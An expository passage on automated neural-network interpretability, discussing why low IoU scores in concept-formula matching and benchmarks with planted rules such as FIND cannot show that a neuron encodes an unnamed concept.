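Even this proof would apply only to one language, one set of images and one range of activations. When many formulas have similar low scores, the neuron may respond to nothing in particular, or the list may lack the right concept while dozens of others each overlap with it slightly. The cut-off can also produce a low score by itself. Suppose a neuron's top 0.5 per cent of activations all fall on sky, and sky covers 15 per cent of the pixels. The IoU of "sky" is then 0.5 ÷ 15 = 0.033, below the threshold, even if the neuron's full range of activations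 follows the sky closely. The proof would therefore show only that no formula of up to three listed concepts matches the neuron's strongest activations, not that the neuron is uninterpretable.

Planted rules can't close this gap, because designers have to write them in a language they already have. FIND used Python functions and topics from Wikidata, and the planted circuits came from short programs. An explainer may fail to find such a rule, but the words or operators for it always exist. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore describe FIND as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for automated interpretation. None of these benchmarks tests the case where a network has learned something nobody has named.

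Researchers can simulate a limited language by building a detector for a known rule, then searching for that rule in a language that lacks a concept it needs. For instance, they could build a detector for vertical rails and search only formulas made from Broden's concepts, which don't include vertical rails. They could then look in real neurons for the same pattern of scores and formulas that the missing concept produced. But they could do this only for concepts they had thought of themselves.
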